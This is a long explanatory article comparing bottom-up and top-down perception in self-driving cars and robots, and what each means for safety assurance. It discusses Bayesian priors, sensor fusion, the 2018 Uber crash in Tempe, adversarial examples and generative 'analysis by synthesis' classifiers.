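# Bottom-up and top-down perception in safety-critical machines, and what feedback from the world model does for assurance

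## What do bottom-up and top-down perception mean in a machine?

In an autonomous machine such as a self-driving car, a drone or a mobile robot, perception is the set of functions that turn sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, which engineers call the world model. It includes nearby objects, their positions and speeds, the layout of the road, and a prediction of how all of this will change over the next few seconds. The machine uses the world model to plan its movements, so it cannot plan a path around a cyclist who is missing from the model.

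A machine can build its world model bottom-up or top-down. Bottom-up perception starts from the sensor data. Software interprets each camera image or radar return, then combines the interpretations (sensor fusion) into a world model, and little information flows back from the model to the earlier stages. Top-down perception starts from the world model. The software uses the model to predict the next sensor readings, then corrects the model using the difference between the predicted and actual readings. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the bottom-up design as the conventional one. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) argues that systems whose failure can kill people should use the top-down design instead.

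### A pedestrian behind a parked van

A car is driving down a residential street at 30 km/h. A van stands at the kerb ahead, and a woman hidden behind it is about to cross.

The car has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The cameras produce grids of brightness and colour values. The lidar produces a cloud of points, each with a direction and a distance, and most of the points in this part of the street lie on the side of the van. The radar measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects its signal. None of these data are labelled "van" or "pedestrian". When the woman takes her first step, the data change only slightly. A strip of new pixels appears beside the van's rear edge, a handful of lidar points appear where there had been open road, and there may be a weak radar return that merges with the van's.

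Jha and colleagues compare the world model to an annotated map showing roads and junctions, vehicles and pedestrians, fixed objects such as mailboxes, and signs with their meaning. One common component is a list of objects with the location, size, velocity, type and probable intention of each. Another is an occupancy grid, which divides the ground into squares and records how likely each square is to contain something. In this scene, the list should soon include a pedestrian moving into the lane.

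The planner must then predict where she will be in one or two seconds, estimate how uncertain that forecast is, and determine whether the car can stop or swerve in time. At 30 km/h the car covers about eight metres a second, so it travels about 0.8 metres in each tenth of a second before the new entry appears.

Something close to this happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), the United States road-safety regulator, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school during drop-off hours. Waymo reported minor injuries. According to the company's account in The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school*, the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA opened an investigation.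 If Waymo's account is right, the car hit a child it had detected at the first opportunity, so safety depends on what the world model holds about hidden space beforehand as well as on how fast the detector works. Jha and colleagues suggest that the model could include "ghosts", low-probability objects in places the sensors cannot reach, so that the planner leaves room for them.

### Three things that "feedback" can mean

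In the bottom-up version of the van scene, an object detector processes each new image and eventually outputs a box labeled "person". Fusion software matches the box with the lidar points, and the world model gains a pedestrian. In the top-down version, the world model already contains the van and the road beyond it, and the software predicts that the next image will show the same van edge and the same empty road. The strip of pixels doesn't match that prediction, and the difference is a prediction error. Jha and colleagues call the error a surprise when it is too large for ordinary sensor noise to explain, and they give a pedestrian stepping into the road as an example.

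Bottom-up systems can still have some feedback, which here means any influence of the world model on later sensing. Engineers use the word "feedback" for at least three arrangements that differ a good deal in what they can do.

The mildest form is memory in the tracker. Most pipelines contain an object tracker, which links each new detection to earlier ones and extrapolates the path of anything that moves. Once the tracker has an entry for the woman, it adds her next detection to her existing history and calculates her speed by comparing the two. The model's state from a tenth of a second ago therefore affects how the system interprets new data. But nothing goes back to the detector, which processes each image without using earlier ones.

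In a stronger arrangement, the world model sends predictions back to the interpretation software. This feedback is central to the top-down proposal. Jha and colleagues give the example of a program that finds traffic lanes by looking for roughly straight painted lines. A bottom-up version searches every frame from scratch. That wastes effort, since the lanes will be nearly where they were in the last frame, and it can fail where the paint is worn. If the software instead projects the known lanes forward in time and gives the result to the lane finder, the search can start in the right place, and the lane finder only has to return the difference between what it finds and what the model predicted.

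The world model can also control the sensor. A system might point a steerable lidar at the gap behind the van, or lengthen a camera's exposure when the vehicle enters a tunnel. This kind of feedback changes which data arrive, whereas tracker memory and predictions only change how the software interprets them. A system can have either of those without adjusting its sensors. Jha and colleagues mention sensor adjustment as one possible response to surprise but say little about it.

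### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The difference between the two directions has a standard mathematical form, which comes from probability theory. Write *z* for the state of the scene (say, "a person is stepping out") and *o* for the observation, the data that the sensors deliver. Bayes' rule then states:

p(z | o) = p(o | z) × p(z) / p(o)

The prior, p(z), is the probability of that state before the new data arrive. The likelihood, p(o | z), is the probability of receiving these data if the state were real. The planner needs the posterior, p(z | o), which is the probability of the state given the data. The term p(o) is the overall probability of the data across all possible states, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

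In a top-down design that uses probabilities, the world model supplies the prior for each new frame. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person-shaped patch appears beside the van in 90% of the frames in which somebody is stepping out, and in 5% of the frames in which nobody is, because of reflections or a poster. If the prior probability of a person stepping out is 1 in 100, the patch raises it to about 15%. Outside a school at drop-off time, the prior might be 1 in 10, and the same patch raises it to 67%. If the prior is 1 in 1,000, the patch raises it to less than 2%. A well-founded expectation therefore lets the car act on weak evidence, but a badly wrong one can make it miss a real pedestrian, at least until more frames arrive.

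Two families of models represent different parts of the rule. A discriminative model learns p(z | o) from examples, mapping data directly to labels, such as pixels to "person" or "no person". A generative model describes how the world produces the data, usually through the likelihood and the prior. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the task with a graphics program that draws a single bear, either a large real one or a small toy, at some distance from the viewer, who must recover its size and distance from the picture. A nearby toy and a distant real bear can fill the same patch of the image. A generative model represents that ambiguity explicitly, because it includes what each bear would look like at each distance and how common each is. A discriminative model does not compute these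 quantities, and anything it has learned about how often bears or pedestrians appear is implicit in its mapping.

The generative model contains more information but takes more computation to use. It predicts data from causes, whereas perception involves inferring causes from data, so the software has to invert the model, often by trying out and refining many candidate states. A discriminative network gives its answer directly, which is a big advantage in a car that travels eight metres a second.

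### Why few real systems are purely one or the other

Peters and colleagues warn against grouping "bottom-up" with "discriminative" and "feed-forward", and "top-down" with "generative" and "feedback". In a feed-forward network, signals pass from input to output without looping back. Most people picture a discriminative model this way, but a discriminative network can contain loops. A feed-forward network can also, in principle, approximate a generative model's answers to any precision.

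Distinguishing the terms also matters for machines because a system can have feedback even when the network inside it has none. The lane finder in the earlier example could be an ordinary feed-forward network, with no internal loop. If the world model selects the part of the image that the network receives, and the network's output then corrects the world model, the system as a whole still has feedback. An engineer therefore has to trace the connections between a car's components to find out whether its perception is bottom-up, because the wiring inside one network doesn't show whether the whole system has feedback.

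Real designs therefore lie along a spectrum. A system that interprets every frame afresh and keeps no memory would be fully bottom-up. The usual pipeline with a tracker is slightly more top-down, and a system whose world model guides only the lane finder is more top-down still. Even the design of Jha and colleagues is not fully top-down. They allow the lowest level of interpretation to keep working from data to objects, assisted by predictions, and if the model turns out to be badly wrong, they would rebuild it from a few frames of bottom-up interpretation.

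Peters and colleagues describe a hybrid in which a fast discriminative pass makes a first guess. Slower generative steps then refine the guess if the input is ambiguous, for instance because part of the object is hidden, and if there is time. A half-hidden pedestrian is an ambiguous input, but there is very little time for refinement.

### The vocabulary of safety

The argument for top-down perception in cars came from safety engineering, which has its own terms. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. For a car, the stated use is limited by its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work safely. An ODD of "on a freeway, in daylight", for example, would exclude the street with the van.

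A guard, or monitor, is a separate component that checks the main system's behaviour as it runs and can override it. Automatic emergency braking is a simple example. It uses radar and applies the brakes according to fixed rules about distance and closing speed. Bloomfield and Rushby think strong assurance is possible for this kind of guard within a narrow ODD, because engineers can understand all of it, unlike a large neural network. However, it may brake harshly or unnecessarily.

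A more capable guard would check the main system's plan several steps ahead by simulating it in the world model and looking for collisions. Such a guard can catch a plan to drive into a known pedestrian, but it can't protect a pedestrian whom the shared model leaves out. Safety therefore depends heavily on the quality of the world model. Jha and colleagues require the model to be "safely approximate" rather than perfectly accurate, meaning that any action that is safe according to the model must also be safe in the real world. A model that omits the woman would fail this requirement, while one that makes her somewhat larger than she is would generally pass, since the car would give her more room.

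### From Helmholtz to the self-driving car

Both views of perception are older than computers. In 1867 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that people see by what he called "unconscious inference". In his account, the mind infers what caused the light on the retina, without effort or awareness. In a passage that Peters and colleagues quote, he said that we imagine in front of us the objects that would have to be there to make the same impression on the nerves.

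The best-known bottom-up account of vision is David Marr's, from 1982. Marr, a neuroscientist, described vision as a sequence of stages that runs from light intensities to edges and blobs, then to the orientation of surfaces, and finally to a three-dimensional model of the scene. He allowed for stored knowledge and attention to influence the process, so his account is largely but not entirely bottom-up. Object detectors in today's cars work in the same direction, but their intermediate features come from training rather than from a theorist.

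In the 1950s researchers at Bell Labs compressed images by predicting each pixel from its neighbours and transmitting only the error. Neuroscientists later applied the same idea to the brain. In their models, higher levels predict the activity of lower levels, which send only the errors upward. In the 2010s the philosopher Andy Clark brought this work together under the name predictive processing. Clark argues that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the actual input mainly to correct those predictions.

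Jha and colleagues carried the idea into assurance in 2020. They describe their paper as purely conceptual, with no mathematics or case study. They reached the design from engineering considerations and noted its match with theories of the brain as a further, perhaps surprising, similarity. That match should not count for much yet, because Peters and colleagues, who come in roughly equal numbers from the two camps, call the algorithm of primate vision unknown and suspect that it combines both approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, later set the proposal within a wider account of how to justify confidence in AI systems. In a shorter paper that year, they recommend several layers of diverse guards for the near term and leave perception that engineers can assure, "possibly based on predictive processing", as a longer-term challenge.

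Supporters of top-down perception argue that a machine that keeps predicting its sensor data gains a continuous check on its world model. They say a safety case can use this check, which a bottom-up pipeline lacks. Supporters of learned systems, including end-to-end systems trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving decisions, reply that a network with enough data and some memory can learn the same context without an explicit prediction loop. They add that a loop built on a wrong model may confirm that model's mistakes.

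## How does a bottom-up pipeline build its picture of the road, and how did one fail in 2018?

Many self-driving systems use a modular pipeline, which divides perception among several programs that each pass their results to the next. In *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built a complete pipeline from published designs to measure how much computing power it needs. It works mainly from camera images and has a detector, a localiser, a tracker and a fusion engine, followed by planning software that chooses the car's path and speed.

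### The four stages

The detector receives a camera image and returns a list of objects. Each entry normally has a box around part of the image, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector is usually a neural network trained on a very large number of images in which people have marked the objects. Such networks tend to produce many more boxes than there are objects, so the software deletes duplicates and any box whose score is below a fixed threshold. A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or give a real object the wrong class. When two people walk close together, the software can also delete one person's box because it looks like a duplicate of the other's.

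The localiser works on the same images in parallel. It finds landmarks and uses them to calculate the car's position to within tens of centimetres. If that position is a metre out, the software misplaces everything else by the same distance relative to the lanes on its map, and a cyclist at the edge of the road may appear to be in the car's own lane. Lin and colleagues also found that the localiser's computing time varied widely, so even a correct position can arrive too late to be useful.

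The tracker links the detector's boxes across frames. Even a bottom-up system needs this stage, because one frame gives an object's position but not its speed (Roy, Cobb and colleagues, 2022, *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*). The tracker extrapolates from each object's short history, called a track. It often uses a Kalman filter, a standard method of weighing a predicted position against a measured one. Trackers commonly fail by swapping the tracks of two pedestrians whose paths cross. If the detector misses a person for several frames, or if a new detection doesn't match the old track closely enough, the tracker may also delete the track and start a new one with no speed estimate.

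The fusion engine places the tracked objects and the car's own location in one three-dimensional coordinate system, producing the world model that the planner uses. In a car with several kinds of sensor, it also has to match lidar points to camera boxes. If one sensor has shifted slightly on its mount, or records its data a few hundredths of a second before another, the same cyclist can appear in two places, and the world model may then contain two cyclists or one in the wrong position.

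Lin and colleagues argue that the whole chain should take less than 100 milliseconds and run at least ten times a second, so that the car reacts faster than a human driver, who needs about 600 milliseconds when expecting an interruption and 850 when not. Detection, tracking and localisation took up more than 94% of the computation in their system. Ordinary processors were too slow to meet the limit, so the team had to move this work to graphics processors or specialised chips.

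Their diagram of the pipeline has no arrow from the tracker back to the detector. In the street with the parked van, if the woman's new box scores slightly below the threshold, the software deletes it before it reaches the tracker, the only component with information suggesting she would be there.

Some designs reduce this limitation by adding to the basic pipeline. A tracker can accept low-scoring boxes that lie close to an existing track, and many newer networks process several frames together, so the detector itself can use information from earlier frames.

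### What a per-frame threshold discards

A low detection score can still be strong evidence. Suppose a pedestrian is present in one in ten situations like the one beside the van, so the prior probability is 0.1. The detector gives the patch a score of 0.4. Suppose the score is calibrated, meaning that 40% of patches with this score contain a pedestrian. If the threshold is 0.5, the software deletes the box.

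The strength of the evidence is easier to see in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before the image arrived, the odds of a pedestrian were 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Afterwards they are 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3, so the image has multiplied the odds by six. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. It means the image is six times as probable with a pedestrian there as without one.

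Now suppose that the next two frames bring evidence of the same strength, and that the detector's errors in different frames are independent. Each frame multiplies the odds by six again:

- after one frame, 1/9 × 6 = 2/3, which is a probability of 0.40
- after two frames, 2/3 × 6 = 4, which is a probability of 0.80
- after three frames, 4 × 6 = 24, which is a probability of 0.96

At ten frames a second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first. By then, a system that accumulated evidence across frames would be nearly certain that someone was there, while one that applied the threshold to each frame separately would have deleted the box three times and would still show an empty road. Radar engineers have long known about this loss of evidence and sometimes avoid it with track-before-detect, which combines weak returns over several scans before deciding whether there is an object.

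But the calculation depends heavily on independence, and successive camera frames are often far from independent. The things that mislead a detector usually last longer than a tenth of a second. A poster of a person stays on the wall, low sun keeps shining into the lens, and a reflection moves only slightly along the side of the van. The network also applies the same weights to these nearly identical images, so it tends to repeat its mistakes.

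Suppose that a false patch reappears in the next frame 60% of the time, and a real pedestrian 90% of the time. Each reappearance then multiplies the odds that the patch is a real pedestrian by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The probability rises from 0.40 to 0.50 after two frames and to 0.60 after three. If a false patch were as likely to reappear as a real pedestrian, the probability would stay at 0.40.

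Calibration can also fail. Roy and colleagues note that neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers when the input is unlike their training data. If a system simply multiplied such scores, one persistent mistake would soon look like a certainty. Designers who want to keep the weak evidence therefore need to estimate how strongly the errors are correlated, and the correlation will differ between a clear afternoon and a wet night.

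### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Combining different kinds of sensor is one way to make errors in the evidence less closely linked. For example, a poster that looks like a person in a camera image appears as a flat wall in lidar data. Jha and colleagues consider it plausible that different kinds of sensor fail independently, but they do not assume this for several networks interpreting the same images. The benefit depends partly on where in the pipeline the software combines the data.

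In early fusion, the software combines raw or nearly raw sensor data before interpreting them. It might attach the colour of the matching camera pixel to each lidar point and give the coloured points to a single network. Faint traces of a pedestrian in the camera and lidar data can then reinforce each other. However, the method needs very precise alignment in space and time. If one sensor stops working, the network may also receive a kind of input that was not in its training data.

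In intermediate fusion, a separate network for each sensor converts that sensor's data into features, which are numerical descriptions of things like edges, surfaces and shapes. The software places the features from all the sensors on a common grid, often a view of the road from above, and another network finds the objects in it. This preserves much of the weak evidence. But the numbers in the grid have no obvious meaning, so an engineer who wants to know why the system missed a pedestrian has little to inspect.

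In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and a fusion stage then merges the lists. Engineers can test each part separately, and a faulty sensor doesn't corrupt the interpretation of the others. However, each sensor's software has to decide alone. If the threshold were 0.5 and the camera and radar software each gave the woman beside the van a score of 0.4, both would drop her from their lists and the fusion stage would have nothing to merge. Late fusion also needs a rule for disagreements, such as taking a vote, averaging the results, or giving priority to one sensor, and the choice can matter a great deal.

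### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the United States agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

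The car had a roof-mounted lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the class to assign a goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from its goal and its tracking history. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary at their last detected location. It also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measured their speed.

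The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes how the software merged its sensor results. The software used a priority scheme that favoured some tracking methods over others and accounted for how recent each observation was. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's history to predict its path. The NTSB timeline shows that the software reclassified the woman many times.

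| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
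| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected her when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system tracked her until the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her class changed, the software treated her as a new object with no record of earlier movement. When the class then held for a moment, as it did 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car, rather than cross in front of it. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner had no reason to avoid her.

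The changing labels were only part of the problem, because the software's assumptions about how each kind of object moves were wrong for her even when the label was steady. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds, her class was "other", and the software predicted that she would stay where she was because it did so for every object of that class. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved about 1.4 metres in that second, which lidar can easily measure. At 3.9 seconds the software had a short history for her, but it combined this with the goal of a vehicle and predicted the wrong path.

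### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, with the woman partly in its lane, the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system recognised an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or one that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms, and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. But the software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

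When the second was over, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Even without the delay, the limits would have prevented strong braking. Because deceleration could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and it had only 1.2 seconds before impact.

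Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but the test vehicle switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

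The car's ordinary production system had a much simpler model of the road than Uber's and did not need to recognise the pedestrian six seconds ahead, yet it would probably have prevented her death or made the impact much less severe. It is a good example of the independent guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but Uber had disabled it without replacing everything it could do.

However, the NTSB formally found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Investigators attributed part of the problem to automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying close attention to a system that rarely fails.

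They also found that Uber had done little to counter this tendency. About five months before the crash, it had cut each car's crew from two operators to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The company had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for the risks of testing on public roads. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its training prepared operators for people crossing outside crosswalks, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and the lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It also cited weak state oversight and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

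### What the crash can and cannot prove

Jha and colleagues use the crash as their main example of what is wrong with bottom-up perception. They identify two related faults, which are that the tracker kept a very poor model of the world and that the fusion method did not use what the model already contained. Roy and colleagues, a group that includes Jha, repeat this explanation almost unchanged.

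The recorded data support much of this. The lidar had been tracking something across the road for several seconds, but the software repeatedly discarded the most useful information it had, that the object was moving sideways. It should have kept the object's past positions when it changed the label. Jha and colleagues suggest that a model could consider both bicycle and pedestrian and favour whichever better predicts the next position, since bicycles generally travel with the traffic and pedestrians tend to walk across it. In Tempe, that comparison would have favoured the pedestrian.

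Their account of the sensor fusion fits the data less well. They attribute the flickering labels partly to a tracker that prioritized first one sensor and then another. In the timeline, however, only the first label comes from the radar, and all the later ones come from the lidar. The priority scheme may have had effects that the timeline doesn't show, but most of the visible instability comes from the lidar classification changing over time. Keeping the object's history when its label changed would have helped directly, while a better rule for choosing between radar and lidar would not have fixed the problem.

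Uber made that change after the crash. Its revised software uses all of an object's earlier positions even when the object's class changes, and it can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. The company also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and began to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

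Uber ran this simulation itself after changing many things at once, so the result does not show how much the retained history contributed. The perception changes that the NTSB describes improve the tracker's memory and its assumptions about pedestrians, but none of them sends a prediction back to the detectors. If the simulation is right, the mildest form of feedback, together with better assumptions and classification, was enough in this case. The crash is therefore good evidence that a perception system should preserve what it has learned about an object, but only weak evidence that the model must also guide the interpretation of each new image.

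The crash also shows how top-down perception could go wrong. Uber's software already contained strong expectations about how objects move, and they didn't include a person walking a bicycle across the middle of a block. A world model built by the same engineers could easily have included the same assumption and wrongly predicted that the woman would continue along the lane. The claimed advantage of the top-down design is that it would have detected the error at the next lidar reading, and at each one after. The car already did something similar for its own location by continually matching the landmarks it detected against those on its stored map. The investigators describe no equivalent check that could have raised an alarm when the woman's position didn't match the software's prediction.

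The proposal's supporters now base weaker claims on the Uber crash than they did in 2020. In their June 2025 revision of *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's fusion method "particularly poor" and accept that developers now use better ones. An experimental car from 2018 is therefore a poor guide to how often a current system will lose track of a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby still object that nobody knows how to provide assurance for the better methods. A modern tracker might well have avoided the crash in Tempe, but a safety case needs a justified limit on how often the tracker will fail on streets its designers have not seen, and a good record in the cases already examined is not enough to establish one.

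## Is working backwards from sensor data to objects inherently fragile?

Jha and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify a limit on how often a bottom-up pipeline's networks will fail, and they attribute this to the direction of the inference. The street causes the camera image, but the detector infers the street from the image. Researchers call this anti-causal inference because it runs from effect to cause.

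Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, explain the idea with a handwritten digit. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes the hand to leave marks on the paper. A program that reads the digit has to infer the intention from the marks. An object detector likewise has to infer what is in the street from the pixels it produced.

### The argument in steps

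Jha and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Objects in the world cause the sensor data.
2. Different arrangements of objects can cause the same data. An image of a bicycle may come from a bicycle, or from a picture of one on the back of a van.
3. A detector learns statistical associations between pixel patterns and labels. It has no account of how a bicycle or a van produces an image.
4. Its answers are therefore trustworthy only where the world varies as smoothly as the curve that the network has fitted, and wrong answers can lie very close to right ones.
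5. Adjusting the network cannot remove these errors, so the rest of the system has to detect or tolerate them.

The third step relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's description of deep learning as very sophisticated curve fitting. The fourth draws on experience with older safety-critical systems, which often fail in unanticipated cases that behave quite differently from neighbouring cases. In a 2022 talk, Jha and colleagues set the target for autonomous systems at 100 times better than a human driver, with failure probabilities of one in a billion or lower, so even very rare errors matter.

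### Adversarial examples as evidence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. Researchers have found alterations that mislead a given network on almost any image, and small stickers that make a network misread a real traffic sign. Most research treats adversarial examples as attacks and looks for defences. Jha and colleagues think this misses their real significance, which is that a correctly classified image may differ by only a few pixels from several that the network would misclassify. If so, a system might make such an error without any attacker, perhaps because of dirt on the lens.

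In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) measured how random and deliberate changes to a standard collection of handwritten digits affected recognition. An ordinary network read 99.1% of the unaltered digits correctly. It still read 96% correctly when random noise of a limited overall size was added, but only 8% with the most damaging changes of the same size that the team could find. Small changes could therefore cause errors on most digits, but random noise rarely did. Low sun and wet roads, unlike random noise, alter many pixels in a coordinated way, so neither the 96% nor the 8% can be used to predict how often a detector will fail in traffic.

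Adversarial examples weaken a common step in safety arguments, from "the detector handled this test image" to "it will handle images very much like it". That is a serious problem when the target is one failure in a billion. But adversarial examples are evidence about trained networks, and they don't show that working backwards from sensor data to objects is what makes those networks fragile.

### Ambiguity affects both directions

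The second step of the argument is true of any system that infers the world from data. With a prior of 1 in 100, there was about a 15% chance that the person-shaped patch beside the van was a pedestrian. A discriminative network with unlimited training frames from the same street would learn that figure directly, because about 15% of the frames with such a patch would contain a pedestrian. By Bayes' rule, an ideal model gives the same posterior whether it is generative or discriminative, so the direction of inference alone makes no difference.

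Some inferences are also unstable whichever method a system uses. Suppose a car has two cameras 30 cm apart and measures distance by how far an object shifts between their images. Suppose also that the shift in pixels equals 300 divided by the distance in metres. A truck 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the estimate by about 30 cm. A truck 100 metres away shifts by only 3 pixels, so the same error changes the estimate to 75 or 150 metres. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, cite this kind of instability as one reason why a simple process can be hard to reverse. But a generative model also has to report a range of roughly 75 to 150 metres, because the images don't contain enough information for a more precise estimate.

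Adversarial examples are a different problem from ambiguity. A person can usually still recognise the object in the altered image, so the image contains enough information for the right answer, and an ideal discriminative model would give it. The network fails because of what it learned from its limited training examples. Jha and colleagues treat ambiguity and fragility as parts of one problem, but ambiguity doesn't explain this fragility.

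### What a model of causes could add

If direction matters, it must be because real models are imperfect. They learn from limited data, and conditions change after training. A model of how objects produce data can also be used to check an answer by regenerating the data from it.

Schölkopf and colleagues argue that learning to infer causes directly from data is fragile when conditions change. They assume that how a cause produces its effect stays the same when the cause becomes more or less common. Suppose a sensor measures distance with an error of up to one metre either way, and every object in the training data is between 10 and 20 metres away. A reading of 20.8 metres must then come from an object between 19.8 and 20 metres away, so a network trained on these data learns to answer 19.9. If the car later meets objects at up to 50 metres, the best answer to the same reading becomes 20.8,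 and the network's answer is 0.9 metres too low. The rule for how distance produces a reading, "distance plus or minus one metre", is still correct. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling how causes produce data and then applying Bayes' rule. They say that their paper proves no theorems and contains no new experimental data.

An engineer can sometimes make the same correction to a discriminative network. If the network's scores are calibrated and pedestrians have become rarer than they were in training, the engineer can get the correct odds by dividing the network's odds by the old prior odds and multiplying by the new prior odds. The forward model has a clearer advantage when the change is more complicated.

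Kilbertus and colleagues focus on checking possible causes against the data. Their example is a program that classifies a photograph by rendering a large library of objects from every angle with a realistic graphics engine until it reproduces the photograph. They prove that a program with the correct model of how causes produce data, and a finite list of causes, will either find a cause that fits or establish that there is none, and they conclude that nothing can fool such a program.

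This guarantee holds only if the program already has the correct model. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that flaws in the graphics engine could cause errors and that a good model may be hard to learn. The search also returns a possible cause of the image, which may not be the actual one. If a real bicycle and a painted one would produce the same image, the program may return either. To choose between them, it needs other knowledge, such as whether bicycles are allowed on this road.

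Kilbertus and colleagues also explain why working backwards so often succeeds. Some processes are as easy to reverse as to run forwards. Networks usually have to recover only a broad label, such as which digit a person wrote, rather than everything that went on in the writer's brain. With enough data, a network can learn even a complicated inverse for inputs like those in its training set. They worry that networks may extrapolate poorly to inputs unlike any in that set, which is a weaker claim than that all anti-causal inference is fragile.

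### Recognising digits by redrawing them

Schott and colleagues tested the idea on the handwritten digits, using a method called analysis by synthesis. They trained a separate generative model to draw each digit from 0 to 9. To classify an image, their program compares it with 8,000 candidate drawings of each digit, then refines the best candidate for each in 50 steps. It chooses the digit whose model reproduces the image best, after allowing for how unusual the drawing is.

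They compared it with an ordinary network and with one from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Madry's team used adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. The table gives the percentage of digits each program read correctly under the worst changes Schott and colleagues could find.

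| Program | Clean images | Limited total change | Each pixel changed by up to 30% of the brightness range | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Analysis by synthesis, pixels rounded | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

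Redrawing the digits helped a lot against two kinds of change and very little against the third. Adversarial training protected the network mainly against the third kind, which was the one used in training. The version of analysis by synthesis with rounded pixels did fairly well on all three. But rounding alone raised the ordinary network's score in the fourth column from 0 to 64%, so much of the 77% probably comes from rounding. Rounding is possible only because the digits are almost entirely black and white.

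The generative method had two other advantages that would matter to a safety case. Unlike the discriminative networks, including the adversarially trained one, it did not confidently label images that no person would recognise as digits. Schott and colleagues could also calculate a size below which no change to an image could alter the answer. This limit averaged 0.69 on their scale, against 0.48 for an earlier discriminative method with a similar guarantee, though their calculation assumes that the search finds the best possible drawing.

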